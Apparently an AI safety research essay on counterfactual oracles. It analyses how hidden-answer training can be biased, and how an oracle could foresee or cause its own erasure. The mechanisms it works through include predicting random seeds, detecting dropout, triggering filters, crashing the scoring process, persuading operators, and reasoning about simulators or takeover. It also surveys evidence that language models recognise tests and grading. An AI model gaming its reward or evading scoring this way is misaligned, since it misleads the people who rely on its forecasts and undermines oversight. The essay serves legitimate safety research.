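More data would only increase the auditor's confidence, a problem Meng calls the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." A million episodes include about 11,000 hidden ones, and the usual 95% confidence interval for their average output runs from about 94.2 to 94.9. With a hundred million episodes, the interval would be a tenth as wide but still centred on the wrong value.

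Meng also explains why a cleverer analysis of the same sample would not help. Estimating the correlation between being in the sample and having a certain outcome requires cases outside the sample. If the sample alone were enough, the identity would give the exact error, which is impossible without some knowledge of how the sample arose. Pollsters can work out the correlation once officials have counted the votes in an election.

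For an oracle, the equivalent of the official count would be the outcomes that read episodes would have had if nobody had read the forecasts. If readers cannot affect the outcome, as with the weather, these are the outcomes that occurred, and comparing them with the forecasts would expose the error. But such questions hardly need a counterfactual oracle. When readers can affect the outcome, the design leads people to expect a gap between forecasts and results in read episodes, like the one in the experiment with 26 companies. The factory's managers would see forecasts of 94.5 and output of about 100, and could easily conclude that reading the forecasts had made everyone work harder.

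Meng suggests using similar datasets to find a plausible range for the correlation, then checking how much the conclusions change across that range. For the factory, maintenance records might show how often emergencies happen and how often they blank the screens. Designers who log the cause of each erasure can also reweight the hidden episodes or discard those that something other than the coin erased.

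### A fair coin and an uncertain oracle

Suppose now that the coin really is the only thing that hides answers. The oracle may not be certain of this, and its best answer depends on its own beliefs. Say it gives probability 0.0001 to being in a test where the developers hide every answer. Otherwise, it believes that the coin hides answers at rate ε. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is in a test, given erasure, is

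0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.9999ε).

The possibility of a test accounts for about 1% of the oracle's chance of being scored when ε, the probability that the coin hides an answer, is 0.01. That share rises to about 9% when ε is 0.001 and 99% when ε is 0.000001. The oracle can still assign a test a very low probability, but its answer affects its reward only if the answer stays hidden, and when the coin almost never hides an answer, a test becomes the more likely reason for one to stay hidden.

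The arithmetic is the same as for emergencies, although the test, unlike an emergency, may not exist. Even when the hidden episodes are a fair sample of the world, the oracle can answer as if it were in a test. How much harm this does depends on how the oracle predicts a test would be scored. If it predicts that the developers would use typical past results, its forecast barely changes. If it predicts that they would score every answer against a placeholder value of 50, and the normal outcome is 100, it answers 99.5 when ε is 0.01 and 50.5 when ε is 0.000001.

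*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) discusses a similar problem for predictors such as language models, which people steer by giving them observations to take as given. To prevent self-fulfilling predictions, people could describe a world where they had promised to ignore the model's output if a random number generator produced a certain number, and where that number came up. The paper notes the resemblance to a counterfactual oracle. Even a deceptive AI could not control a truly random number, but the model might assign some probability to such an AI having hacked the generator or tricked people into trusting a fake one. The less likely the number, the more plausible these explanations become.

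The paper derives a minimum probability for events that people can safely ask such a model to assume. Suppose the model gives some probability to a hostile superintelligent AI that can fake any observation. If people ask the model to assume a less likely event, the hostile AI becomes the better explanation, and the model may predict what that AI would do. The minimum depends on the model's beliefs, which its developers may misjudge. For a counterfactual oracle, ε should similarly be well above the total probability the oracle gives to all hypotheses that make erasure nearly certain. To keep the combined weight of those hypotheses near 1% once erasure is assumed, ε must be about a hundred times that total.

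People in hidden episodes could draw similar conclusions. Hubinger and colleagues point out that people who see a very unlikely draw may suspect they are living in a simulation and change their behaviour, which the predictor would then have to account for.

### Simulations and a hostile takeover of the reward

In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Wei Dai worries that the oracle might come to believe, perhaps correctly, that the world is probably a simulation. It might then expect whoever runs the simulation to change the training signal at some point to reward answers that serve their interests. An oracle in the real world that reasoned the same way would give the same answers, and could end up handing the world over to the simulators.

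Dai also worries about hostile agents on Earth, such as an unaligned AI or an unfriendly government. An oracle that foresaw such an agent taking over its training signal would have a reason to give answers that please the agent at its users' expense. Dai says that neither this problem nor the simulation one is specific to counterfactual oracles, but objects to Armstrong and O'Rourke describing their designs as safe.

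Rare erasure makes these worries worse only if the feared scenario also makes erasure more likely. Suppose the oracle assigns a 1 in 40,000 chance to a hostile agent taking over the scoring during the months between an answer and its score. If the takeover is independent of the coin, its probability given erasure is still 1 in 40,000, whatever the value of ε. But suppose the oracle assigns the same prior probability to an agent already being in control and hiding every answer. Given erasure, that probability rises to 96% when ε is one in a million, but only to 0.25% when ε is 0.01.

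Even a small chance of a takeover can matter if the agent can enter any value. An oracle rewarded for reporting an average would raise its forecast from 100 to about 200 if it assigned a 1 in 40,000 chance to the agent recording an output of 4 million. A scoring system that rejected values over 150 would limit the increase to about 0.001. Such a cap works for factory output, but it is hard to see an equivalent for long text answers.

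It is less clear why a hostile agent would reward the oracle for a harmful answer. Nobody reads the answer in a hidden episode, so the agent gains nothing in its own world by doing this. A commenter on *Contest* pointed out that the agent would have to give something up in its own world to gain influence in a world where the erasure never happened. Whether an agent would do so depends on its decision theory.

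The simulation argument involves similar demands. David Matolcsi gives an example in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024). People ask an honest oracle whether, in ten years, their president will approve of having gone to war with aliens or of having given in to their demands. On ordinary evidence, war is the better choice. But the oracle reasons that simulations of oracles at such turning points take few resources, and so are probably far more numerous than real cases. It guesses that the simulators' values are closer to the aliens', and that they will arrange for presidents to approve of giving in. It therefore recommends giving in, and real people lose territory because the oracle thought it was probably in a simulation.

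Commenters objected that nobody knows what simulators want, so their possible influences should cancel out. Matolcsi replied that simulators with different values would still share an interest in people handing power to an AI that works out what simulators want and does it. He attributes the oracle's mistake largely to its being asked for a probability. Decisions in the real world affect far more than decisions in a small simulation, so people should weight each possibility by what is at stake in it. Scoring an oracle only for accuracy doesn't reward it for doing this.

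### Whether an oracle would reason this way

Seeing a reliable record of people reading its earlier answers gives the oracle some protection, because it can then reject the idea that it has always been in a test where every answer is hidden. The record is weaker evidence against occasional tests. By a standard rule of thumb, n episodes without an erasure rule out erasure rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence. If the coin's rate is 0.01, about 300 such episodes are enough to show that tests are no more common than deliberate erasures. If the rate is one in a million, this takes about three million episodes, and the coin would probably have hidden a few answers by then.

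Simulators could forge any record, so the simulation hypothesis is harder to reject. Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025) examines this problem for an idealised predictor that favours hypotheses that shorter computer programs can generate. Wyeth argues that moments important enough for simulators to interfere with should have short descriptions. There are only so many short descriptions, so such moments must become rarer over time. If they keep passing without interference, the predictor should eventually reject the hypothesis that it is in that kind of simulation. But Wyeth thinks this could take many years, and that the possibility of interference might still influence the predictor at important moments.

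Dai had argued that an uneventful history need not count against the hypothesis. Simulators could stop each simulation soon after interfering and use the computing power to start another from the real world's latest, undisturbed state. At every moment, most copies of the predictor would then be simulated, and all of them would remember an uneventful past. Wyeth sees no obvious logical flaw in the overall argument but lists many requirements. The simulators' universe must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, and have enough computing power for a great many simulations. Its inhabitants must also care a great deal about influencing other universes. Wyeth guesses that the problem does not arise in practice.

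All this assumes an oracle that weighs hypotheses about its own situation and works out which answer earns the most reward, but training may not produce one. A commenter on *Contest* argued that one should ask which model training would select, not what a reward-seeking model would do. The commenter assumed by default that training picks whichever model best predicts the outcomes in the hidden episodes so far. If those outcomes are real factory outputs, a model that answers as if it were in a simulation will predict them badly, and training will select against it. Matolcsi agreed in the comments on his post that training will not produce oracles like the one in his story.

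Emergencies can bias even an unsophisticated oracle. A network trained on squared error learns the average outcome across the cases where its answer was hidden, including any excess of emergencies among them, whether or not it can reason about why the answers were hidden. For systems built by ordinary training, faults and operators' habits are therefore a more pressing concern than simulations.

The selection argument is less reassuring for more capable systems, because training can only penalise mistakes that show up in the hidden episodes. Dai raised this problem about tampering with the scoring. A model that aims for true accuracy and one that aims for whatever the scoring machine records will behave identically until they can tamper. Similarly, a model that expects simulators to interfere only at a future turning point would make normal predictions until then.

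Hubinger and colleagues hope that a network will not devote capacity to the simulation hypothesis, since it does not help with the training task, but they add that a network which learns a very general method of searching for explanations would consider it anyway. They would prefer a model that treats its data as coming from specific physical sensors, and so never considers what simulated sensors would record. They doubt that training alone can ensure that, and think people would probably need to inspect a model's internals to be confident of this.

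## Erasure the oracle can foresee

A hiding schedule that the oracle can see does not bias its forecast the way an undetectable power cut does, at least if the oracle is an ideal reasoner. It weakens the oracle's motivation instead, because every answer gets zero reward when the oracle knows people will read it.

### Erasure only on Sundays

In the shop example, unread sales average 40 on Sundays and 100 on other days. Suppose the coin now hides half of all Sunday answers and no others, and the oracle can see the date. With g(o) = o² and a true expectation of m, the expected score is m² − (o − m)², so an error of 10 lowers it by 100 when the answer is hidden. That error therefore lowers the expected reward by 50 on a Sunday and doesn't affect it on a Monday, when answers are never hidden.

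The oracle also loses no reward by manipulating its readers on a Monday. If some answer would lead people to release the oracle, as Armstrong and O'Rourke assume, giving it on a Sunday sacrifices reward, because it is almost certainly a poor forecast and nobody reads it in the episodes that determine reward. On a Monday, it earns exactly as much as an honest forecast, so a pure reward-maximiser has no reason to manipulate its readers or to be accurate.

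With the rewards tied, any slight leftover preference decides the answer. Suppose training has left the oracle with a weak preference for high forecasts that people read, worth δ for each unit it adds to the forecast. If q is the probability of erasure, raising the forecast by d gains δ(1 − q)d and loses qd² on average. The best exaggeration is therefore

d = δ(1 − q)/(2q).

With δ at 0.02, the forecast is too high by 0.01 when q is 0.5, by about 1 when q is 0.01, and by about 100 when q is 0.0001. A very small chance of erasure therefore does little to limit the exaggeration, and when q is zero the reward does not limit it at all.

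A real oracle might not be certain that a Monday answer will be read. But if the schedule rules out erasure on Mondays, only a departure from the schedule can hide a Monday answer. Suppose a power cut on one weekday in 10,000 hides the answer and cuts the shop's sales to 10, while the scoring system keeps running. If the schedule hides no weekday answers, power cuts account for all hidden weekday episodes, and the best answer is 10. If the coin hid one weekday answer in a hundred, power cuts would account for only about 1% of those episodes, and the best answer would be 99.1.

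A trained network gets no feedback on weekdays, so its weekday forecasts depend on how it extrapolates from Sundays. It may well answer 40 on a Monday.

### Positivity

Statisticians who estimate a treatment's effect from medical records need every kind of patient to have had some chance of receiving it, which they call positivity. If doctors never give a drug to pregnant women, data on other patients cannot show what it does in pregnancy without further assumptions. For an oracle, the "treatment" is leaving the answer unread, so positivity requires P(E | x) to be above zero in every context x where people want to use the answers.

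Unequal chances of erasure are easier to correct for than zero chances. If the coin hides half of the answers on Sundays and one in a hundred on other days, an analyst can restore the true mix of days by counting each hidden Sunday twice and each other hidden day a hundred times. The estimate is fragile, because a single unusual non-Sunday counts as a hundred. If the coin never hides answers on other days, the analyst has no hidden answers from those days to reweight.

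Christiano's *Human in counterfactual loop* gives two reasons not to let the chance of consulting a person fall to zero: people need to stay in practice, and the predictor needs data. He thinks a sophisticated system could manage with very little data. For example, someone who hears a colleague ask for care with some boxes can predict that the colleague would object to dropping them, without ever having seen a box dropped. This is a reasonable answer to the shortage of data, but an oracle that could work out Monday's sales from other evidence would still have no incentive to report them, because it would get no reward for doing so.

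Bengio and colleagues propose a predictor whose deployed answers are never selected for reward, so there is no random draw for it to foresee. Their safety argument relies instead on dangerous predictors being rare at every level of training loss, and on training giving no signal that favours them.

### How an oracle could see erasure coming

An oracle can most obviously foresee erasure from a fixed schedule, but it may also be able to predict what its operators will do. Suppose people ask whether a dam will survive tomorrow's storm. The oracle can infer that few operators would let a coin hide the answer, and if its operators have overridden the coin for such questions before, it has good evidence that they will do so again. The operators may intend to respect the coin this time, but the oracle's motivation depends on its own estimate of P(E | x).

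The oracle can also tell from some questions that it will get no score even if its answer is erased. For example, if doctors will try a treatment only after reading a favourable forecast, erasing the forecast means there will be no result to score it against.

Even a computer's coin flip can be predictable, because computers usually generate "random" numbers by applying a formula to a starting value, the seed. Anyone who knows the formula and the seed can calculate every later draw. One simple kind of formula repeatedly multiplies a number, adds a constant and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on sequences generated this way. The transformers learned to predict sequences with multipliers and constants they had not met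 in training, for moduli up to 2³².

In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) tried a harder family of generators, which scramble the result of this formula before releasing it. The family includes the default generator in NumPy, a widely used software library. Transformers trained on one type of generator with 2¹⁶ possible internal states predicted new sequences almost perfectly after seeing 128 numbers. Even when a simpler generator of the same size hid most of its output and released only one bit at a time, the network reached 95% accuracy by the 256th bit.

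The number of outputs needed for 90% accuracy grew as half the square root of the modulus, reaching about 1,000 at 2²², the largest modulus tested. NumPy's default generator has a modulus of 2¹²⁸, for which the same rule would require about 9 quintillion outputs, so this method is not a practical way to predict it.

A badly chosen seed seems a more likely weakness. Suppose a programmer seeds the generator with the time in seconds, and the oracle knows the code and the year. The oracle then has about 32 million possible seeds to consider, few enough to try one by one. With a coin rate of 1%, learning whether an answer was hidden gives the oracle about 0.08 bits of information, so a record of roughly 300 episodes could be enough to identify the seed. An oracle that sees only the current question doesn't have this record.

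In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano writes that he would be surprised if researchers ever needed a cryptographic generator, one that no feasible computation can predict. He is probably right about ordinary training. An accurate forecaster gains nothing by foreseeing erasure, so training does little to make a network learn the generator. Tao and Barkeshli's networks learned theirs because predicting it was their whole task, and the largest experiments used about five billion numbers. His remark is less reassuring about a very capable oracle with an aim other than accuracy. Christiano himself wants an almost perfectly robust version for extreme cases, and a cryptographic generator is so easy to add that there is little reason to omit it.

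### When to flip the coin

The published designs flip the coin at different times. Everitt and colleagues flip it after people submit the question, but don't specify whether the oracle has answered by then. *Human in counterfactual loop* flips it before the system makes its prediction, and *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* makes the selection after the learner produces its output.

If the coin flip comes before the oracle answers, the result could leak into the oracle's input, perhaps through a log file or the behaviour of staff preparing for a hidden episode. Flipping the coin after the answer is fixed removes this risk, but only if the result was not already determined. A pseudo-random generator's seed determines all its future draws, so a late flip gives no protection against an oracle that can calculate the sequence. With a late flip, the answer could also influence the draw.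 An early flip prevents this if nobody can change the result afterwards.

Training software can undo the benefit of flipping the coin late. Suppose an oracle answers in its normal operating mode, the coin selects that episode, and the software then runs the network again in training mode to calculate the update. If the update is based on the second answer, the oracle is trained on an answer it produced after the selection. Some training methods also change the network in ways that could reveal the selection. Dropout, for example, randomly switches off parts of a network during training to make what it learns more robust, and developers turn it off when the network is in use.

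A network may be able to notice this. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, showed eight open-weight models two sentences and disturbed the models' internal activity on one of them with dropout or random noise. They then asked which sentence had been disturbed. When the disturbance was strong enough, every model was right about 80% of the time or more, and most reached 100%. The models were much worse at telling dropout from noise. Without examples, only two became more accurate at identifying both as the disturbance grew stronger.

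The experiment shows a possible cue that is not in the question. Designers could remove this cue by scoring the original answer and keeping the network's settings the same in both kinds of episode. The experiment does not show that a model can recognise its own training, because none of the eight models had undergone either disturbance in training, according to their technical reports.

### Christiano's guarantee

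Christiano's guarantee is that a learner cannot notice any difference between training cases and the rest if it cannot predict the selection. This is correct for the inputs. If every context has the same chance of selection, the two groups contain the same mix of contexts, so analyzing a context cannot help anyone guess its group better than chance.

Christiano's stated condition is that the learner cannot predict when answers will be hidden, but the hidden outcomes must also be representative. An undetectable power cut meets the first condition and can still violate the second. Christiano's design avoids this problem because it picks the cases by a deliberate random draw.

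His conclusion that good behaviour on the training cases carries over to the others holds for average failure rates, but not for every case. Suppose an oracle answers a million questions, the coin hides 1% of the answers, and one answer in 100,000 is disastrous. The oracle will give about ten disastrous answers, and there is roughly a 90% chance that none is among the 10,000 hidden ones. In that case, the oracle would have a perfect training record, and people would read all ten disastrous answers.

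The guarantee weakens gradually as selection becomes more predictable. A learner's failure rate in read episodes is at most its failure rate in hidden episodes multiplied by the largest ratio between any context's share of read episodes and its share of hidden ones. With a fair coin, that ratio is 1. In the schedule that hides half of Sunday answers and one in a hundred others, the other six days make up 11% of hidden episodes and 92% of read ones, so the ratio is about 8.6. An oracle that fails in 1% of hidden episodes could therefore fail in up to 8.6% of read ones. If only Sunday answers are ever hidden, the ratio has no upper limit, and an oracle that never fails in hidden episodes could still fail on every other day of the week.

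### Whether language models can tell tests from real use

The closest evidence on whether a trained oracle would notice such differences comes from language models. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether it came from a benchmark or a live product, choosing the questions that worked best for that model. Their main measure is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing scores 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. They examined model families from three companies, and the newest model in each family did best.

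Part of the signal came from the transcripts' style. Which model had written a real-use transcript explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like such transcripts seemed, although it should have made no difference. The study also measures what models can do when asked directly, not how often they consider the matter unprompted, and Li and colleagues had no way to check whether the models answered honestly.

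Counting a model's spontaneous remarks about being tested avoids the prompting but probably misses many cases where the model recognizes a test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that the language model Beam mentioned being tested about as often in safety tests as in normal use, except in one test for jailbreaks. The report warns that the absence of such remarks is no evidence that a model is unaware. Measurements of internal activity can detect some unspoken recognition. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites signs of it in about 26% of problems from a standard coding benchmark and 16% of those in a test of destructive coding, compared with under 1% of real conversations.

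Recognising training is closer to foreseeing erasure, because rewards are given during training. Anthropic examined this in the June 2026 system card for its model Claude Mythos 5. In coding tasks where models might exploit the grader, internal signs that the model thought it was being graded became more common as training went on, but these signs were rare in transcripts of everyday use within the company. Anthropic concluded that the model "can distinguish the training and deployment distributions".

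The recognition had some effect on behaviour, mostly on presentation. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with grading, the model earned less reward in training and showed fewer habits that graders seemed to like, such as flagging minor decisions as judgment calls. They saw no serious increase in misaligned behaviour. The equivalent worry for an oracle is that it would answer more carefully when it expects a score.

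None of these experiments involved a fair coin. The tests and training tasks differed from real use in content, format or both, whereas the hidden questions in a counterfactual design are real. Anthropic's tests partly support this distinction. Among its simulated scenarios, those built from real coding sessions aroused the least suspicion, though two of three measures still showed a clear gap between these and genuine sessions. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, notes that some suspicion may be unavoidable because many dangerous tasks do not yet arise in normal use. Choosing the hidden questions at random from real ones removes that cue, but operators would bring it back if they exempted the most serious questions from erasure.

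An oracle can still have an incentive to answer accurately when a noticeable cue helps it predict erasure. Digital Applied (2026), summarizing Anthropic's system card, reports signs of grader awareness in about 24% of episodes in high-risk coding training and 3% in real use. Suppose a cue appeared in 24% of hidden episodes and 3% of read ones, and the coin hid 1% of episodes overall. An oracle would estimate the chance of erasure at about 7.5% if it noticed the cue and about 0.8% if it did not. It would have an incentive to be accurate in both cases, but a leftover preference would distort its answer about ten times as much without the cue as with it.

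## Erasure the answer can bring about or prevent

An oracle that can foresee erasure but not influence it still gets the most reward by answering accurately, as long as erasure is possible. In other cases, the answer helps determine whether it is erased, such as when operators withhold forecasts that could cause panic or a filter blocks certain words. The oracle can then raise its reward by changing the chance that its answer is scored, as well as by being accurate.

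Suppose erasure tells the oracle nothing about the outcome, so that the average of F in hidden episodes is the same for every answer. The expected reward for an answer o is then

P(E | o) × E[S | E, o].

If the first factor varies with the answer, the oracle does best by balancing accuracy against its chance of being scored. It gains from erasure when its expected score is positive, and from having people read its answer when that score is negative.

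### Two scoring rules that stop being equivalent

The score built from g(o) = o² is 2Fo − o². We call this the bonus rule because an accurate forecaster's expected score under it is never negative. We call −(F − o)² the penalty rule because its score is never positive. Armstrong and O'Rourke treat the two as equivalent because they differ only by F².

Suppose F has mean 10 and variance 4. The expected score in a hidden episode is 100 − (o − 10)² under the bonus rule and −4 − (o − 10)² under the penalty rule, so both are highest when o = 10. Now suppose the system hides most answers with probability 0.01, but hides the answer 14 with probability 0.05 and the answer 7 with probability 0.001.

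| Answer | Chance of erasure | Bonus rule: expected score if hidden | Bonus rule: expected reward | Penalty rule: expected score if hidden | Penalty rule: expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.001 | 91 | 0.091 | −13 | −0.013 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 100 | 1.0 | −4 | −0.04 |
| 14 | 0.05 | 84 | 4.2 | −20 | −1.0 |

Under the bonus rule, the oracle does best to answer 14, which earns more than four times as much as the honest answer. Under the penalty rule, it does best to answer 7, which cuts its expected loss by about two-thirds. Either way, people usually read the distorted answer, since even 14 stays hidden only one time in 20.

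The equivalence fails because the reward contains I_E · F², and although the oracle cannot influence F², here it can influence I_E. The average of F² is 10² + 4 = 104, so the expected rewards under the two rules differ by 104 × P(E | o). In effect, the bonus rule adds 104 to the reward for every erasure. If all answers have the same chance of erasure, this raises their expected rewards equally and doesn't change which answer is best. Armstrong and O'Rourke's equivalence therefore depends on erasure being independent of the answer.

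The distortion can also be gradual. Suppose each unit added to the answer raises the chance of erasure by 1% of its current value. Setting the derivative of the expected reward to zero gives a best answer that is too high by about 0.005 times the expected score for honesty, as long as this error is small. The best answer is then about 0.5 too high under the bonus rule and 0.02 too low under the penalty rule.

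Under the bonus rule, the size of the error depends on the units. If F is a temperature averaging 10 degrees Celsius, the best answer is half a degree too high. In kelvin, the same average is about 283, an honest answer's expected score is about 80,000, and the best answer is about 200 degrees too high. The penalty rule gives the same small error on both scales. If a fair coin decided erasure, neither rule would produce an error on either scale.

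The sign of the expected score can also differ between questions. Everitt and colleagues describe a machine that gives the oracle 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one. If the oracle is 90% sure of its answer, its expected score is 0.8 and it gains from erasure. If it is 30% sure, its expected score is −0.4 and it gains from having people read the answer.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, study a more general form of this problem. In one of their examples, traffic is hard to predict on Route A and easy to predict on Route B. A forecaster can wrongly predict a jam on Route A that sends all the drivers to Route B, where its forecast is accurate, so nobody checks the forecast for Route A. Boeken et al. prove that, under mild conditions, no ordinary scoring rule can guarantee that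 correct forecasts score best when forecasts influence which case arises, even if they don't affect the outcome within each case. For an oracle scored by the penalty rule, having its answer read is like Route B, because the reward is then zero however bad the forecast is.

### How an answer can change its own chance of erasure

Operators who withhold alarming answers create this incentive if the system still scores them. Suppose people ask for the probability of a flood as a whole-number percentage. Operators withhold all answers of 50% or more, and the automatic process scores those answers as usual. The coin hides one in a hundred of the other answers.

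Suppose an oracle under the penalty rule is 99% sure of a flood. If it says 99%, the system always scores the answer, and the expected loss is 0.0099. If it says 49%, the expected squared error is about 0.26, but the system scores the answer only one time in a hundred, so the expected loss is 0.0026. The oracle therefore minimizes its expected loss by saying 49%, as it does whenever its true estimate is between 50% and about 99.7%. The operators meant to prevent panic, but they have given the oracle a reason to understate the risk of a flood.

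Under the bonus rule, the same policy leads the oracle to exaggerate. If it thinks a flood has a 30% chance, an honest answer has an expected reward of 0.0009, while an answer of 50% has an expected reward of 0.05 because the operators are sure to withhold it. The oracle therefore answers 50% whenever its estimate is between about 25% and 50%, and nobody reads the answer. This does less harm than a false reassurance, but people lose forecasts that the operators would have released.

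It also matters when operators withhold an answer. If they do so only after the coin has selected it for reading, and the reward stays at zero, the oracle neither gains nor loses from their decision. If they screen answers before the coin flip and nobody scores the ones they withhold, an alarming answer has no chance of being scored. The incentives then reverse, so the penalty rule favours alarming answers and the bonus rule favours reassuring ones.

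The safety argument assumes that nobody reads a hidden answer, which is false if an operator reads each answer before deciding whether to hide it. The oracle could then write an answer meant to persuade the operator to override the coin and release it. Under the penalty rule, an answer that succeeds earns zero, the highest possible reward, so the oracle again has a motive to manipulate people, though now only the operator.

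Automatic content filters replace this human reader, but the oracle may be able to trigger them without making its forecast less accurate. Suppose the filter blocks answers that seem to contain personal data, and the system counts every blocked answer as erased. An oracle using the bonus rule could give its honest forecast of 10 and add an invented home address. This would raise the chance of erasure from 0.01 to 1 and the expected reward from 1 to 100. Its forecasts would have excellent scores, and the only sign of a problem would be that the filter blocked nearly all of them.

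An answer that crashes the display works the same way if the system records it as hidden. Under the bonus rule, the oracle gains by crashing the display while leaving the scoring process running. Under the penalty rule, it gains by crashing the scoring process, since an unscored answer incurs no penalty. Either bug could go unnoticed for a long time if ordinary answers never trigger it.

Scoring several questions together strengthens the oracle's incentive to distort an answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest that a single erasure event could cover many questions, with a reward equal to the sum of the scores. For 20 questions like the one in the table, scored by the bonus rule, honest answers have a combined expected score of 2,000 and an expected reward of 20. Suppose operators withhold the whole batch if any answer reaches 30. An answer of 30 has an expected score of −300, so it would be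 a bad choice on its own. In the batch, one such answer lowers the combined expected score to 1,600 but makes erasure certain, which raises the expected reward to 1,600.

All of these effects can create incentives for an oracle that optimizes only its score on the current question. Armstrong and O'Rourke's requirement that the oracle ignore later rewards does not remove these incentives, because the erasure and the score both belong to the same episode.

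### Answers that change later procedures

An answer can also affect how people handle future questions. After reading a frightening forecast, operators might raise the coin's rate, exempt some topics from erasure or install a stricter filter. If the current episode has already ended, only an oracle whose objective includes later episodes gains from these changes.

Such an oracle could gain a great deal by influencing the coin's rate. Suppose it expects 10,000 more questions like the one in the table. Under the bonus rule, persuading operators to double the rate to 2% would raise its total expected reward by 10,000, while the honest answer to today's question has an expected reward of only 1. Under the penalty rule, persuading them to halve the rate would reduce its total expected penalty by 200, while even the most accurate answer possible today has an expected penalty of 0.04.

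Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, draw a similar distinction. An oracle that maximises its total accuracy over all future predictions benefits from being asked many questions quickly, preferably easy ones, while one that minimises its total inaccuracy benefits from being asked fewer. They note that a counterfactual oracle could have either aim. Although it would be predicting what happens if nobody reads its answers, it could distort those predictions to influence which questions people ask it in the real world.

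The boundary between episodes can be less clear than it looks. If the coin flip comes a week after the answer, a leaked answer could change the procedure before its own draw, which could benefit even an oracle that doesn't care about later questions. Rubi and Johannes add that an oracle's decision theory matters. An oracle that cares only about the current question might reason that its past and future copies will choose as it does. It could then give a less accurate answer now because that choice is evidence that the other copies are also giving answers that help it.

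### Whether training would find these answers

So far the oracle has been a system that works out which answer has the highest expected reward. A natural objection is that supervised training does not search for ways to influence erasure. The derivative of the expected reward makes this precise. Writing P(o) for the chance of erasure and s(o) for the expected score in a hidden episode, it is

P′(o)s(o) + P(o)s′(o).

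The term with P′ is the gain from changing the chance of erasure, and the term with s′ is the gain from greater accuracy. In supervised training, the software compares an already hidden answer with the outcome and adjusts the network so that similar answers move closer to such outcomes. It treats the erasure as given, so the average adjustment follows only the accuracy term. In the example with mean 10, the network settles on 10 under both scoring rules.

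In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the system tries various answers, and the software makes those with higher rewards more likely. Under the bonus rule, the answer 14 gets a higher average reward because the system scores it more often, so a network that tried it often enough would learn to give it, even without understanding why. Developers who train an oracle this way therefore cannot rely on the objection.

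The counterfactual approach does not require a reward to maximise either. When Christiano asked whether the reward function was necessary, Armstrong replied that a sequence predictor could replace it. A predictor that only fits past outcomes from hidden episodes does not choose between more and less erasure. Bengio and colleagues' predictor is appealing for a similar reason.

Supervised training can still go wrong even though it doesn't search for anything, because the network gets a correction only when its answer is hidden. A network that has drifted to the answer 7 gets a correction about once in 1,000 episodes, compared with once in 100 for most answers. If operators always override the coin when they see a frightening forecast, a network that wrongly gives frightening forecasts may never be corrected.

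Commenters under *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* debated a closely related question, whether training could produce an oracle that tampers with its own scoring. Turner compared making the scoring machine hard to hack with confining a dangerous AI, since in both cases people are still running a system that looks for ways to hurt them. Christiano replied that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network to reduce its loss, would not optimise for tampering. He thought the problem belonged under inner alignment, the study of whether a trained system pursues the goal its training was meant to instil. He accepted that a model which gave itself zero loss by hacking the scoring would stop receiving updates, but pointed out that so would a model that interfered with its training in any other way.

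Dai concluded that the requirement was harder to meet than he had thought. Even a model that aims for a genuinely small gap between its answer and the outcome could try to change the outcome. People need a model that minimises the gap while acting as if it had no influence on the outcome, which Dai called "a rather unnatural kind of agent". An oracle whose answers can affect erasure would also have to act as if it had no influence on erasure.

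A commenter named Ofer asked whether training one episode at a time might still produce a model that plans across episodes. Ofer imagined an algorithm that randomises all of a model's parameters whenever the model fails an episode and leaves them alone whenever it succeeds. If the algorithm runs for long enough, it should end with a model that arranges to succeed in every future episode, because any other model eventually fails and is randomised.

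Ofer's algorithm would favour models that avoid erasure if it were applied to a counterfactual oracle. Suppose only hidden answers can fail. A model whose answers stay hidden 1% of the time, and fail half the time when hidden, lasts 200 episodes on average. A model whose answers stay hidden 0.1% of the time lasts 1,000 episodes on average, even if every hidden answer fails. The algorithm therefore favours the second model, which forecasts worse, even though neither model plans ahead.

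Christiano replied that Ofer's algorithm ignores the boundaries between episodes and in effect optimises total performance. He suggested asking whether an algorithm is more likely to produce a policy if that policy leads to high rewards in later episodes. For Ofer's algorithm, the answer is clearly yes. He said that most commonly used algorithms are known to optimise the reward within each episode, at least roughly. Ofer later agreed that the argument does not apply to gradient descent but thought it might still apply to evolutionary algorithms, which keep the models that do well and discard the rest.

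Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, called a model's concern with later episodes non-myopia and distinguished two ways it could arise. Some training methods reward it directly, such as population-based training, which compares many models over time and copies the most successful. Ordinary training might also produce it by accident, if models that care about the future are simpler or easier to find. Dai doubted that this would happen in supervised training, because gradient descent should keep reducing a model's non-myopia as long as that lowers its loss in the current episode. Hubinger answered that in reinforcement learning the boundary between episodes is artificial, and an agent in the real world might naturally keep planning past it.

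Rubi and Johannes are less confident than Dai that training would remove farsightedness. In the comments on their post, one of them said that a model would more likely than not care only about its current prediction, but that no gradient pushes it towards this and nobody can currently test for it. They differ from Dai partly because they mainly discuss training on historical data, where predictions have no effects, so farsighted and short-sighted models give the same answers and have the same loss. In a counterfactual design, a farsighted oracle that distorts its answers will also distort some that turn out to be hidden, and training will penalise those errors. This protection disappears if the oracle can foresee erasure.

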